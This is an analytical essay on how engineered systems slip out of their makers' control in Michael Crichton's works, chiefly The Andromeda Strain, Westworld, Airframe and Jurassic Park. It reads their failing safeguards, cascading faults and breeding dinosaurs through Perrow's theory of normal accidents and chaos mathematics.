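# Complex systems that escape their designers in Michael Crichton's fiction

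## Crichton, the six works and the plot they share

Michael Crichton (1942–2008) was an American novelist and film-maker whose stories repeatedly show an expensive, closely guarded system failing in a way its makers had ruled out. He took a medical degree at Harvard in 1969 but never obtained a licence to practise. His training in a Boston hospital had left him disenchanted with a culture that seemed to him to put doctors' reputations ahead of patients. By then he was already selling novels under pen names. The first, *Odds On* (1966), anticipates his later theme. Thieves use a computer program to plan a hotel robbery, but unforeseen events get in the way. Under his own name he helped to create the techno-thriller, a suspense story whose plot turns on technology described in realistic detail. His books have sold more than 200 million copies, and more than a dozen have become films. He also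 directed several films.

Erik Stengler, who teaches science communication, argues in *Beyond the Techno-thriller* that the label "techno-thriller" is too narrow for Crichton, whose real subject was what science and technology do to people and society. That description also covers the hospital drama *ER* and most of the early pseudonymous novels. For the stories about failing systems, the two descriptions hardly conflict. Stengler's table of techno-thrillers lists space exploration and "automated safety measures" as themes of *The Andromeda Strain*. The protective equipment is part of that novel's subject, as it is to some degree in the other five works in which Crichton used the plot most fully.

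| Work | The system | Who built it, and why | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Andromeda Strain* (novel, 1969) | Wildfire, an underground laboratory for organisms from space | The US government, to contain and study them | An organism breaks the seals and starts the countdown of a bomb that would feed it |
| *Westworld* (film, 1973) | Delos, a resort of three theme parks full of androids (lifelike robots) | The Delos corporation, to sell holidays at $1,000 a day | Breakdowns spread among the androids, which kill guests |
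| *Jurassic Park* (novel, 1990) | An island park of cloned dinosaurs | The genetics company InGen, to sell entertainment | The animals breed, and the fences lose power |
| *Airframe* (novel, 1996) | The N-22, a wide-body airliner | Norton Aircraft, to sell to airlines | A pilot not certified for the N-22 overreacts after an error message |
| *Timeline* (novel, 1999) | A quantum machine that sends people to the fourteenth century | The technology company ITC, for commercial gain | A grenade wrecks the landing pad and strands the travellers |
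| *Prey* (novel, 2002) | Swarms of microscopic robots | The nanotechnology company Xymos, as a new imaging technology | The swarms reproduce, evolve and hunt |

Companies built five of the six systems, and two of those companies sell amusement. Crichton arrived at the idea of a dinosaur park by reasoning that genetic research is expensive and nobody has a pressing need for a dinosaur, so the most likely reason to make one would be to entertain people. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, in its entry *Crichton, Michael*, reads *Jurassic Park* as a case against uncontrolled genetic engineering "done in secret, and in haste, and for profit". Secrecy and profit also drive the plots of *Timeline* and *Prey*. In *The Andromeda Strain* there is no profit motive, but the project is secret for a military reason, because the satellite that brings the organism to Earth was collecting microbes for use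 as weapons.

*Westworld* is not based on a novel. Crichton explains on the film's page of his official website that the story did not work in prose because the guests live out scenes from old films. Each of the three linked parks copies a popular film genre, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Westworld*. He traced the idea to seeing astronauts at the Kennedy Space Center train to make their responses, even their heartbeats, as predictable as a machine's, and to seeing a mechanical Abraham Lincoln at Disneyland stand up every fifteen minutes to deliver the Gettysburg Address. Other directors adapted his novels *The Andromeda Strain*, *Jurassic Park* and *Timeline*, and a scene that viewers remember may not be in the book. Steven Spielberg's *Jurassic Park* (1993) also drops much of the novel's scientific talk.

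### Four terms

A complex system has many interacting parts whose joint behaviour is hard to predict from the parts alone. In a large airport, for example, each gate, crew roster and baggage belt is easy to understand, but it is hard to tell from them how half an hour of morning fog will affect the evening's departures.

A safeguard is a part or rule that people add to prevent a failure or limit its effects. For example, a household fuse cuts the current to an overloaded circuit.

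In a cascading failure, one fault causes or exposes others until the whole system breaks down. Regional blackouts often happen this way. A power line fails and its load shifts to neighbouring lines, which overload and switch off, and the load then shifts to lines even less able to carry it. The relays that switch the lines off are safeguards, and each may work exactly as its designers intended.

Emergent behaviour is behaviour of a group that is not built into any of its members. On a busy motorway, one driver brakes slightly, the next brakes a little harder, and some way back the traffic stops, although the road is clear and no driver meant to stop it.

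### The plot in seven steps

Den of Geek's *Westworld Was the First Draft of Jurassic Park* links the two park stories in its title. Crichton himself at first avoided the idea of a dinosaur park because it seemed too close to his film *Westworld*. The two works share a sequence of events that also fits the other four, though more loosely.

1. An organisation gains a new power, such as lifelike androids, living dinosaurs or travel to the year 1357.
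2. It keeps that power on a closed and usually remote site. Wildfire lies under the Nevada desert, InGen's park on an island off Costa Rica.
3. It presents its safeguards as sufficient. InGen raises only female animals, and alters them so that they cannot live without lysine, a nutrient that the park supplies.
4. Someone objects, or early signs of trouble appear, and the people in charge carry on.
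5. Something small goes wrong, often in a part of the system that nobody was watching.
6. The trouble spreads faster than the staff can understand it, and they lose control.
7. The survivors get out by improvising. In *Westworld* a guest, Peter Martin, finds that burning torches hide him from an android that tracks him by his heat.

Only *Jurassic Park* has every step of the plot in full. *Westworld* comes close, but the cause of its first fault is unclear. The synopsis on the *Westworld* page attributes it to a programming error, but in the film the technicians see breakdowns appear in one world after another and never determine the cause.

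In *The Andromeda Strain*, the danger is an organism that comes from outside and that nobody designed. The fourth step is weak, because the government took the risk seriously enough to build Wildfire, and the scientists get into trouble more by overlooking things than by dismissing warnings. One of them stops the bomb, but they don't defeat the organism, which mutates into a harmless form on its own.

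*Airframe* departs furthest from the sequence. The N-22 is a passenger aircraft in ordinary service with an excellent safety record, so the novel has no startling new power and no closed site. The accident happens at the start, and the plot works backwards from the injured passengers to the cause. The novel does include a warning, since other N-22s had had trouble with their slats, the movable panels on the front edge of the wing, and Norton assumed it had fixed the problem. But the loss of control is brief, and the aircraft survives.

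The machine in *Timeline* never gets out of control. The travellers lose their means of getting home, and the threats to their lives come from medieval soldiers and from an ITC employee whom repeated trips have driven insane. In *Prey*, the fifth step is misleading. A manager blames the swarms' escape on badly fitted air filters, and the narrator learns only at the end that Xymos released the swarms on purpose.

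The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says that the world at the end of a Crichton story, "though shaken, tends to be the same world as before". This fits *Airframe*, where the sale that the accident had threatened goes through. It fits two of the others less well. In *Jurassic Park*, unknown animals are moving through the Costa Rican jungle after the dinosaurs' island has burned. In the epilogue of *The Andromeda Strain*, a crewed spacecraft burns up on its return to Earth, presumably because the organism has attacked its heat shield.

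### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

The step from a small fault to a general collapse most needs explaining. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), a study of high-risk technologies, the Yale sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents should be expected when two conditions occur together.

One condition is complex interaction. Parts fail in every large system, and designers plan for that, but they cannot plan for every way two or three failures might combine. When an unforeseen combination occurs, the operators cannot make sense of it in time. The other condition is tight coupling, in which parts are linked so closely that trouble can spread before anyone can step in. A tightly coupled process cannot be delayed, its steps must follow a fixed order, and a failed part has no easy substitute.

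Perrow thought that complexity or tight coupling alone was far less dangerous than the two together. A university is complex, but if one department falls into confusion, the rest carry on teaching. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers can trace how its parts affect one another. When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, some failure will eventually spread through it, however carefully people run it. Perrow called the result a "normal accident" because it follows from the way the system is built. Such accidents need not be frequent, but over enough years one becomes likely.

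His model case was the nuclear plant at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In March 1979 the pumps that fed water to its steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but valves in their pipes had been left shut. A relief valve opened correctly to let off pressure but then stuck open, while a light in the control room suggested that it had closed. The operators concluded that the reactor held too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The plant could have survived most of these faults singly, but together they gave the operators a plausible but wrong picture of the reactor's condition.

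Under Perrow's theory, safeguards can also add risk, because each one adds parts and new ways for parts to interact. The political scientist Scott Sagan, who took up Perrow's work, added that workers may take less care because they trust a backup device, and managers may use the extra margin of safety to run the system faster.

Other researchers dispute the theory. Some point to what they call high reliability organisations, such as naval aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which operate complex and tightly coupled technology for long periods with few accidents. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in 2001 that even Three Mile Island was not a normal accident, because ordinary management failures explain it. By the same reasoning, if competent managers could have prevented a disaster in Crichton's fiction, Perrow's theory does not account for it, however complicated the machinery.

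Perrow's book appeared fifteen years after *The Andromeda Strain* and eleven after *Westworld*, so it cannot have influenced either. A resemblance between the book and the four later works would not prove that Crichton had read it. This report uses the book only to analyze his plots.

### What Crichton changed in *Frankenstein*

The older model for a creation that escapes its maker is Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein* (1818). Victor Frankenstein, a student, gives life to a creature, abandons it in horror, and loses his family and his closest friend to its revenge. Christopher Lehmann-Haupt, reviewing *Jurassic Park* for *The New York Times*, called it a superior specimen of the Frankenstein myth. Stengler gives the theme of *Genes*, an unpublished Crichton screenplay from 1989, as "Frankenstein revisited".

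Crichton's main change was to replace the lone maker with an organisation, as the drafts of *Jurassic Park* show. His first version, a 1983 screenplay, was about a graduate student who recreates a pterosaur, a flying reptile, alone and in secret, which is very nearly Shelley's plot. Crichton found it unsatisfactory and put it aside for years. In the finished novel, a financier, a geneticist, an engineer and a programmer share the student's work, with investors waiting for their returns, and none of these people understands the whole park.

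The change also alters the mistake, because Victor fails to think ahead, while InGen thinks ahead and wrongly believes it has thought of everything. Victor takes no precautions when he makes his creature. Much later he begins to build it a mate, then tears the unfinished body apart, partly for fear that the two would breed. InGen has the same fear from the start and employs specialists to deal with it, which is why all its dinosaurs are meant to be female.

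Crichton's second change was to replace Shelley's private letters with technical documents. Her novel consists of letters from an Arctic explorer who has heard Victor's confession. *The Andromeda Strain* takes the form of a report on a secret government project, with computer printouts and, as Stengler notes, a long bibliography of specialist literature. *Jurassic Park* contains diagrams and DNA sequences, and *Airframe* reproduces an aircraft manufacturer's paperwork. Crichton credited the approach in *The Andromeda Strain* largely to Len Deighton's spy novel *The IPCRESS File*, which had impressed him as an imaginary world made from recognisable techniques and real people.

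The method convinced at least one reviewer, Lehmann-Haupt, who wrote that *The Andromeda Strain* had him believing it was all really happening. It also serves the plot, because a reader who accepts the documents is likely to accept the safeguards they describe, and so begins the story about as confident as the builders. The film *Westworld* gets a similar effect by opening with a television commercial for Delos. Peter Martin remembers its slogan, "Boy, have we got a vacation for you!", at the end, as he sits exhausted on the steps of a dungeon.

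## Small faults that spread: The Andromeda Strain, Westworld and Airframe

### Unread messages at Wildfire

The Wildfire laboratory in *The Andromeda Strain* has five underground levels, each more sterile than the one above it. Reaching the lowest takes nearly a day of disinfectant baths, ultraviolet light and medical checks. Four scientists go down after a satellite lands in Piedmont, Arizona, a town of forty-eight people, and an organism aboard it leaves only an old man and a baby alive. The emergency plan includes dropping a nuclear bomb on the landing site to burn out the infection. The team's leader, the bacteriologist Jeremy Stone, asks for the bomb and starts work believing it has been dropped.

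In fact the President has put off the decision. Word of the delay reaches a teleprinter on the top level, but its bell for urgent messages doesn't ring because a sliver of paper has lodged between the bell and its striker. After nine hours with no apparent message, an officer tests the computers twice. They pass because the tests check electronic circuits and the fault is mechanical. A second teleprinter, on the scientists' own level, prints the same news, but it has no bell and nobody reads the paper that collects in its box.

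Either fault alone would have mattered little. Together they leave the team believing that it can safely take a month, or even a year. They also keep the team from learning that a military jet strayed over Piedmont and crashed. The pilot had reported that the rubber in his cockpit was dissolving, an early sign that the organism has changed. When the scientists finally hear of the crash, they dismiss it as a fluke because they have established that the organism kills by clotting the blood.

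The silent bell also does some good by accident. As soon as Stone learns that Piedmont is still standing, he demands the bomb again. Then the laboratory cultures show that the organism produces no waste and apparently turns energy directly into matter, so a nuclear explosion would feed it. Stone hurriedly withdraws his demand. If the bell had worked, he would have pressed for the bomb sooner, before he knew of this danger.

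The microbiologist Peter Leavitt hides his epilepsy because he expects to lose his job if anyone finds out. One evening he blacks out for ten minutes and forgets an idea about the organism's structure, which he remembers the next day. Robert Wise's 1971 film makes the character a woman, one of the changes Phipps (2014) notes in *The technophobic fantasies of early Michael Crichton*. Her epilepsy does more harm than in the novel, because a flashing display puts her into a trance in which she misses a laboratory result.

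The novel's scientists miss a result for a more ordinary reason. Stone and Leavitt are about to test whether the organisms they have grown still kill rats, but new X-ray data arrives and they go to look at that first. They would have learned from the rat test that they were on the wrong track.

Leavitt's secret matters most when a seal breaks in the autopsy room. The alarm lights flash three times a second, a rate that can set off a seizure. Leavitt collapses on his way to help, and the team's physician, Mark Hall, has to stop and treat him.

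### The seals and the bomb

Wildfire's planners expected seals to break now and then, because contamination had occurred in 15 per cent of cases in other germ-free laboratories. They installed airtight doors that would close off an affected area within half a second. They also accepted some leakage through the air filters. Each layer stops 90 per cent of particles, so three layers let through one particle in a thousand. The planners judged further layers too expensive.

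That multiplication holds only if a particle that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next. Likewise, a second seal in a laboratory adds protection only if whatever broke the first leaves it intact. The organism, which the scientists name Andromeda, mutates into a form that dissolves the gasket material, so it can attack all the gaskets at once. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure. Stone at first attributes the broken seal in the autopsy room to chance, since any rubber seal wears out in time, but minutes later the computer lists one failing gasket after another.

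The planners had reason to expect a mutation. They knew that bacteria change quickly, and in a satellite experiment some had reproduced at twenty to thirty times their normal rate. Crichton writes that the planners ignored both facts.

Once the organism has contaminated the entire lowest level, a nuclear device under the laboratory starts a three-minute countdown. The device is the last safeguard, based on the belief that a nuclear explosion would sterilise the site. The scientists had insisted on local control of it because a leak might leave no time to consult Washington.

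The physics of the danger is weaker than the novel's confident tone suggests. A one-megaton bomb releases energy equivalent to less than fifty grams of matter, so even an organism that captured all of it would gain very little weight. Fifty grams is still tens of trillions of cells the size of bacteria, however, and Stone's greater fear is that the explosion would scatter the organism and multiply its mutations. A nearby passage wrongly claims that an ordinary bacterium dividing every twenty minutes could produce a colony equal to the Earth in size and weight within a day. The colony would weigh a little under 5,000 tonnes after a day and would need almost two days to match the planet.

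### The Odd Man

Only Hall can stop the countdown. He has this power because of the "Odd Man Hypothesis", a fictional study that the novel reproduces as a page from a secret file. In the study, 7,420 people answer yes or no to whether they would destroy an enemy target with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons in ten imagined situations. A computer works out the "right" answer for each situation, and each group of people gets a score for how often its answers match the computer's.

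| Group | Score |
|---|---|
| Married men | 0.343 |
| Married women | 0.399 |
| Single women | 0.402 |
| Single men | 0.824 |

According to the file, an unmarried man should make such decisions. Hall is single, and his score of 0.899 is well above Stone's 0.687. He carries the only key, and nobody else can use it because the lock responds to his body weight and the salt in his sweat. The device goes off on its own unless he cancels it, so he decides only whether to stop it.

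The reasoning behind the rule is poor. The score measures agreement with a computer that has only the information in each scenario, and the scenario turns out to be wrong. The planners assumed that a contaminated laboratory should be blown up, but Hall has to cancel the explosion because of something the team has learned since. When Hall calls the research crazy, Stone does not defend it. He answers that it was "the only way we could get the government" to give scientists control of the weapon.

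The rule also works only if Hall can reach a lock. The plans called for eight locking points on the lowest level, but the builders installed five because of an error, and the other three are due the following month. When the gaskets fail, the airtight doors shut Hall into an area without one. His only way out is the central shaft, where gas and automatic dart guns deliver a paralysing drug to stop escaped laboratory animals. The doses are meant for a ten-kilogram animal and Hall weighs about seventy kilograms, so he stays conscious long enough to reach the level above. He turns the key with thirty-four seconds left. Four seconds later, the system would have begun pumping the air out of the lowest level, where Stone is, to improve the explosion. In the film, as Phipps recounts, lasers defend the laboratory.

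By then the organism no longer harms people. Hall has worked out that it grows only between pH 7.39 and 7.43, a narrow band around the normal acidity of blood. The baby survived because screaming made its blood too alkaline, and the old man survived because aspirin and Sterno, a methanol fuel that he drank, made his too acidic. The theory is correct but comes too late to be of use. The mutated form drifts over Los Angeles without hurting anyone, and the only danger the scientists avert is their own bomb.

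Perrow's two conditions for a normal accident, complex interaction and tight coupling, describe these last minutes well. The doors, the dart guns and the countdown all work as their designers intended, but nobody had considered how they would together affect the man with the key. The coupling is tight because there is no time to spare and nobody can take his place.

The earlier part of the novel fits Perrow's theory less well. Hours pass without harm while the messages go unread. The paper and the epilepsy slow the scientists' understanding, but they do not cause the final breakdown, because Andromeda would have eaten the gaskets without them. The missing locks are a building error that people had noticed and planned to correct, so they can be explained as an ordinary management problem, without Perrow's theory.

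### The sick machines of *Westworld*

In *Westworld*, the first sign of trouble at Delos is a rising rate of android malfunctions. A supervisor reports that since the opening the androids have broken down at the rate the computers predicted, 0.3 malfunctions for every twenty-four hours of operation, and that most of the faults were minor. Then, about six weeks ago, the rate in Roman World began to rise and doubled within a week, and a growing share of the faults were in the androids' central mechanisms. Technicians found and corrected a problem with humidity control, but the rate kept climbing. Medieval World then began to have trouble, followed by Western World.

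To the supervisor, this looks like an infectious disease passing from one area to the next. A colleague objects that the data could be interpreted in other ways and that he finds a disease of machinery hard to believe in. If the androids were wearing out independently, the extra faults should have appeared in all three parks at about the same time. Faults that appear in one park after another suggest a common influence, but not necessarily contagion. The androids share a control centre and a repair service, and either might carry a fault from one park to another, though the film never shows anyone tracing such a route.

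The spreading fault here can be read as a computer virus, years before the public had heard of one. In *Michael Crichton Interview*, an online chat in which Kornbluth and Doorly took readers' questions, one reader credited Crichton with predicting computer viruses twenty years ahead of time. Crichton replied that he did not know which prediction the reader meant.

The supervisor in Westworld tells a doubting colleague that the machines are almost as complicated as living things, that other computers designed some of them, and that "we don't know exactly how they work." Perrow's operators cannot follow an unexpected combination of faults as it happens. The Delos staff are worse off, because they could not fully explain some of their machines even when they were working properly. They can replace a gyroscope, but they cannot say why a robot rattlesnake that should never strike has bitten a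 guest. When they examine the snake, they find that its logic circuits failed to respond, but they find no damage or tampering.

Phipps also suggests, half in jest, that the androids may have had enough of guests who sleep with them and shoot them. That would explain why the serving girl in Medieval World refuses a guest and why the gunslinger hunts a man who has shot him twice. It is a weaker explanation for the snake and for androids that merely fall over.

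After the snake bite, one staff member proposes closing Delos for a month, and another calls that rash. As a compromise, they discuss claiming to be overbooked and admitting no new guests while current guests finish their holidays. The directors decide to stay open because closing would hurt tourists' confidence. Meanwhile, since the gunslinger is already in for repair, technicians make him more dangerous by fitting him with infrared vision and sharper hearing.

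The next morning an android knight kills a guest with a sword. The controllers order it to shut down and get no response, so they cut the power to the androids and then to the whole resort. The androids keep running on stored charge, some for an hour and some for twelve. The control room has no reserve power, so its ventilation stops and its electric doors won't open. The relays that should restore the power have frozen, and the trapped staff suffocate as the oxygen falls below 17 per cent.

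In Perrow's terms, the control room is tightly coupled, because its doors, air and controls all depend on one power supply. The androids are loosely coupled to it, since each has its own store of energy. Loose coupling normally helps, because one part can fail without taking the rest with it. At Delos, however, it lets the androids keep killing people after the controllers switch off everything else.

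The guests' deaths fit Perrow's theory badly. The managers had far more warning than the operators he describes: six weeks of rising figures, an injured guest and a proposal to close. They could have sent the guests home without understanding the fault. The deaths in the control room come closer to a normal accident, although an engineer could have prevented them by asking how people would leave during a power cut.

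### When a safeguard makes things worse

Some of these safeguards merely fail, while others do harm. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would have happened without them. The robot snake would still have bitten the guest if it had no rule against striking, and Andromeda would have escaped even sooner from a laboratory without gaskets, so neither safeguard added to the danger.

The power cut at Delos leaves the androids running and kills the staff. At Wildfire, the alarm light disables Leavitt, the doors trap Hall, the darts nearly stop him, and the bomb would have spread the organism it was meant to destroy. Each safeguard is powerful but relies on an assumption that no longer holds. The darts, for instance, were designed on the assumption that anything climbing the shaft is an escaped animal.

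The message bell is harder to classify. It only fails, but the scientists might have read their own printer if they had not relied on someone upstairs to hear the bell. This illustrates Sagan's point about trust in backup devices.

The novel has a medical version of the same problem. Kalocin, an imaginary drug, kills every virus, bacterium, fungus and parasite, and even stops cancer. Forty men take it daily for a month, and all of them die within six hours of stopping. The drug had wiped out the microbes to which the human body had adapted, and new ones moved in. When the pathologist, Burton, is alone in the contaminated autopsy room and begs for Kalocin, Stone refuses. Real antibiotics can cause a milder form of Kalocin's effect by clearing out the usual gut bacteria and letting the dangerous *Clostridioides difficile* take over, though death within six hours is the novelist's exaggeration.

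Stengler reads *The Andromeda Strain* as a novel about the drawbacks of relying solely on technology in high-security biological laboratories. The last three minutes support this reading, since only a person can see that the automatic response is wrong. But people also leave the messages unread, conceal an illness and postpone the decisive test, so the planners had good reason to want some protection that did not depend on people.

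One bad outcome does not prove that a safeguard was a mistake. Doors that close in half a second would be the right choice for most leaks. The bomb is harder to defend, because it turns a local accident into a worldwide one if the central assumption behind it is false.

### *Airframe*, where the machine is sound

In the same online chat, Kornbluth and Doorly asked Crichton about "systems failure" as the common theme of his books. He agreed, and said that in his experience large technological undertakings "always do go awry". Later he called American air travel "stunningly safe" and compared a few hundred deaths in big jets in a bad year with 43,000 on the roads. Both remarks can be true if things can go wrong often without ending in disaster, and *Airframe* (1996) is about an aircraft designed to keep faults from becoming disasters.

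In *Airframe*, an N-22 airliner flying from Hong Kong to Denver suddenly climbs and dives over the Pacific, throwing people around the cabin. Some die and dozens are hurt before it lands in Los Angeles. The captain blames turbulence. Casey Singleton, who works in quality assurance at the plane's manufacturer, Norton Aircraft, has a few days to find the real cause before the accident endangers a large sale to China. Investigators first suspect the slats, which have given trouble before.

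The slats are involved, but their design is not at fault. A counterfeit part in the wing sets off a false warning in the cockpit. The pilot responds by extending the slats, which changes the shape of the wing and raises the nose. The autopilot would have levelled the aircraft, but he fights it by hand, and each correction overshoots and requires another. He is the captain's son, a pilot who is not certified for the N-22. The captain has left the cockpit and let him take over. A passenger's video from the flight helps Singleton discover who was at the controls.

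The warning is a safeguard that does harm, because the flight would have continued normally without it. The autopilot works, and fails to prevent the accident only because a person overrides it. Norton demonstrates this on a test flight, where the pilot extends the slats, the aircraft begins to pitch, and it steadies itself when he takes his hands off the controls. At Wildfire and Delos, people have to overcome the automatic systems to survive, whereas the pilot on the accident flight needed only to leave the autopilot alone.

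Jennifer Malone, a television producer, also has the passenger's video and builds a story about a deadly aircraft around it. The video shows what happened to the passengers but not why, and she takes the violence as evidence of a bad design. Kornbluth and Doorly suggested to Crichton that the book was something of a tirade against the media. He answered that aircraft makers are very responsible and broadcast journalists are not. His plot is less flattering to Norton, since one of its senior executives tries to use the bad publicity to take over the company.

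The N-22's long safety record partly supports Singleton's side of the argument. In the chat, Crichton reasoned the same way about the Boeing 747, one of which had crashed in 1996. He said the type had been flying for so long that any common problem would already have appeared. A long record is good evidence against a common fault, but much weaker evidence against a rare combination of faults, which is the kind that interested Perrow.

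The accident in *Airframe* is a combination of that kind, involving a fake part, a false warning, an absent captain and an uncertified pilot. Once the aircraft starts to pitch, there are only seconds to understand what is happening. The ending departs from Perrow's pattern because the aircraft survives and the investigators can trace each step to somebody's decision, most plainly the captain's decision to break a basic rule.

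The inquiry reflects well on Norton's design, but an airliner also depends on mechanics, parts dealers and crews whom its maker does not control, and it depends on them for longer than its designers planned. Crichton said in the chat that manufacturers build aircraft to last twenty years. The interviewers said that about 3,000 were already that old and that the number would double within five years. Crichton said that nobody had expected a fleet with an average age above twenty, or knew how it would behave.

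## Systems that change after they are built: Jurassic Park and Prey

In *Jurassic Park* and *Prey*, the designers' knowledge of the system goes out of date while the system is running, and so do the safeguards that depend on that knowledge. Norton Aircraft knows how many N-22s it has built, but InGen, the company in *Jurassic Park*, has lost count of its dinosaurs because they have begun to breed. In *Prey*, the machines also multiply.

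### Three biological controls

InGen's chief geneticist, Henry Wu, makes every dinosaur female and sterilises the animals with X-rays, a method that one of the visiting experts calls unreliable. He also alters them so that they cannot produce lysine, and he expects an escaped animal to die without the lysine supplement in its feed.

The all-female rule fails because of how InGen repaired the dinosaurs' DNA. The company takes the DNA from blood inside insects preserved in amber, and Wu fills some of the gaps in the strands with frog DNA. Alan Grant, a palaeontologist invited to inspect the park, eventually works out that some of the dinosaurs have turned from female to male, as some West African frogs do when they live only among females. *Emergent Emergencies in Complex Ecosystems* (Scherr, 2016) points out that this change requires both the genes and a single-sex population, which InGen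 has provided.

Still, the all-female rule does not cause harm in the way the power cut at Delos does, since a mixed herd would have bred without any trigger. Its worst effect is on Wu, who trusts it so completely that he sees no reason to look for young. The sex change that lets the dinosaurs breed is biologically unlikely. Zoologists have reported sex change in captive reed frogs, but a fragment of DNA chosen to patch a gap would have to carry a mechanism for it that also worked in a dinosaur.

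The lysine control could never have worked. Vertebrates cannot make their own lysine and have to get it from food, so Wu has removed an ability that his dinosaurs would not have had. The unknown animals in the Costa Rican jungle eat beans and chickens, which are rich in lysine. *Ficta* (Brier, 2006), a study of the novel as popular science, describes the dinosaurs as overcoming a defect that InGen had built into them, but they only had to eat food that contained lysine.

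### The animal count

When Grant finds a piece of eggshell, InGen's founder, John Hammond, insists it came from a bird. The mathematician Ian Malcolm suggests a test. The park's computer counts the animals using motion sensors that cover 92 per cent of the land, according to Jurassic-Pedia's *Computer Tally (C/N)*, and raises an alarm if any are missing. The engineer John Arnold runs the count and gets 238, as expected. Malcolm asks him to search for 239 animals, and the computer finds 239. When he asks for 300, it finds 292, and the 54 extra animals belong to five species.

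| Species | Expected | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Velociraptors | 8 | 37 |
| Procompsognathids ("compys", small scavengers) | 49 | 65 |
| Othnielia | 16 | 23 |
| Maiasaurs | 21 | 22 |
| Hypsilophodontids | 33 | 34 |
| The ten other species | 111 | 111 |
| Total | 238 | 292 |

The programmer, Dennis Nedry, had sped up the animal count by letting the operator enter an expected number, and the search stops when it reaches that number. The screen therefore shows the expected number or the actual number, whichever is smaller. A death or escape that brings the population below the expected number shows up at once, but a birth that takes it above that number never does.

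The births also keep the program from catching escapes, as it was meant to do. With 37 velociraptors on an island that should have eight, 29 could leave before a low count set off an alarm. Arnold and Wu feel safe partly because the computer runs two separate surveys. But both check only for the expected number, so the second has the same flaw as the first, much as one mutation at Wildfire makes every gasket fail.

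The staff had also overlooked a clue in a graph of the compys' sizes. LitCharts' *Jurassic Park* explains that InGen had released them in three batches, so the graph should have had three humps, one for each age group. It had a single smooth hump, which Malcolm takes as a sign of a breeding population. This is weaker evidence than the count, because three batches of fully grown animals would also form one hump. Still, anyone who expected three humps should have asked why there was only one.

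Spielberg's film leaves out the count. Crichton, who worked on the screenplay, said in an interview quoted by Slant Magazine that such a film was "not the format to have extended discussions on the scientific paradigm."

### The theft and the restart

The park's barriers are moats and some fifty miles of electric fence, twelve feet high. Nedry switches off the fences when he disables the security system to steal dinosaur embryos for a rival company that has paid him. He plans to be back within minutes, but he loses his way in a tropical storm and a dilophosaur kills him. The tyrannosaur walks out of its enclosure and attacks the visitors' cars while the control room staff search Nedry's code for a way to undo what he did.

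Arnold finally shuts the whole system down and restarts it. The screens come back and the staff begin to put the park in order. But the restart has brought back only auxiliary power, which is too weak to supply the fences. Nobody notices for hours, and by then the velociraptors have escaped from their pen. They kill Arnold when he goes to start the main generator.

Of all the failures in the novel, this second one most closely resembles Three Mile Island. The restart does what Arnold wants and appears to have succeeded, so he has no reason to check a generator he thinks is running. Perrow's theory fits the theft less well, because Nedry acts deliberately. It hardly fits the breeding at all, because that problem grows slowly enough for anyone to deal with, and a proper count would have revealed it long before the storm.

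### Malcolm's argument from chaos

Before building began, Malcolm had told Hammond that the park would fail. He says physicists can describe the motion of planets and pendulums well because mathematicians can solve the equations, but they struggle with turbulent water or weather, where small differences at the start lead to large differences later. He thinks an island of living dinosaurs is like the weather, "inherently unpredictable", so Hammond's plan to control it is bound to fail.

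The mathematics behind the first part of this argument is sound. Chaos is behaviour that follows fixed rules but that nobody can predict far ahead, because tiny differences at the start grow quickly. A one-line rule is enough to produce it:

x' = 4x(1 − x)

Here x can stand for an animal population as a fraction of the most its habitat could ever hold, and x' for the population a generation later. A small population grows almost fourfold, while a crowded one collapses. Two runs of the rule, one from 0.200 and the other from 0.201, go like this:

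| Generation | Start at 0.200 | Start at 0.201 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.201 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.640 | 0.642 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.922 | 0.919 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.822 | 0.837 | 0.015 |
| 6 | 0.971 | 0.992 | 0.021 |
| 8 | 0.402 | 0.129 | 0.273 |
| 10 | 0.148 | 0.989 | 0.842 |

A forecast based on the wrong starting figure would have been quite good for six generations. By the tenth, one population has crashed and the other almost fills its habitat. A small gap between them doubles each generation on average, so a census a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by only about ten generations. The rule always gives the same result from the same start, although Brier lists chaos as "non-deterministic". Long forecasts fail because nobody can measure the start exactly.

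Malcolm overstates the practical limit when he says that money spent on long-range weather forecasting is wasted. Better measurements and faster computers have made forecasts useful to about ten days ahead, though growing errors still limit how far they can extend.

### Does unpredictable mean uncontrollable?

The second part of the argument, from unpredictability to certain failure, does not follow, partly because a chaotic system can stay within bounds. Every number in the table lies between 0 and 1, and a warden who knew that could prepare for the whole range without forecasting any one year. Similarly, a zookeeper does not need to predict a tiger's movements, because the wall contains it wherever it goes in the enclosure.

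Feedback can also steady some chaotic systems, through repeated measurements and small corrections. In the rule above, a population of exactly 0.75 stays there, but the balance is unstable. A population of 0.76 goes to about 0.730, then 0.789, then 0.666, and then varies chaotically. Suppose that each year a warden measures how far the population is above 0.75 and adds twice that amount to the next generation, or removes animals if it is below. If the population starts at 0.76, the rule gives 0.7296, and the warden adds 0.02 to make 0.7496. A year later the population is within a millionth of 0.75, and the corrections are tiny from then on. The warden never needs to forecast more than one generation. The physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke published a general method of this kind in 1990, the year *Jurassic Park* appeared.

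The example does not show that Hammond could have run his park. Its warden knows the rule, can count the animals and can act in time, whereas Hammond's staff know very little about how their animals behave, because nobody has seen them alive before. This ignorance is a good reason to expect surprises, but it would be one even if the animals' behaviour were perfectly regular.

The counting error supports Malcolm's practical case better than his theory does. Feedback works only if the measurement can detect the change that matters, and InGen's count could not detect an increase in the number of animals. A thermostat that could not read above twenty degrees would let a house overheat even if the boiler were predictable. Barger, who reads the novel as being about failures of risk management, is also not sure that the catastrophe was inevitable. A count with no upper limit would have exposed the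 breeding, and a second programmer who understood Nedry's code might have restored the fences.

Malcolm also predicts that a system he calls unpredictable will collapse. This is reasonable if he means that something will fail but he cannot say what or when. The book's structure makes the collapse look more orderly than that. Each of its seven parts opens with a stage of a growing fractal (a pattern that repeats at different scales) and a warning from Malcolm, and the warnings become more serious with each part.

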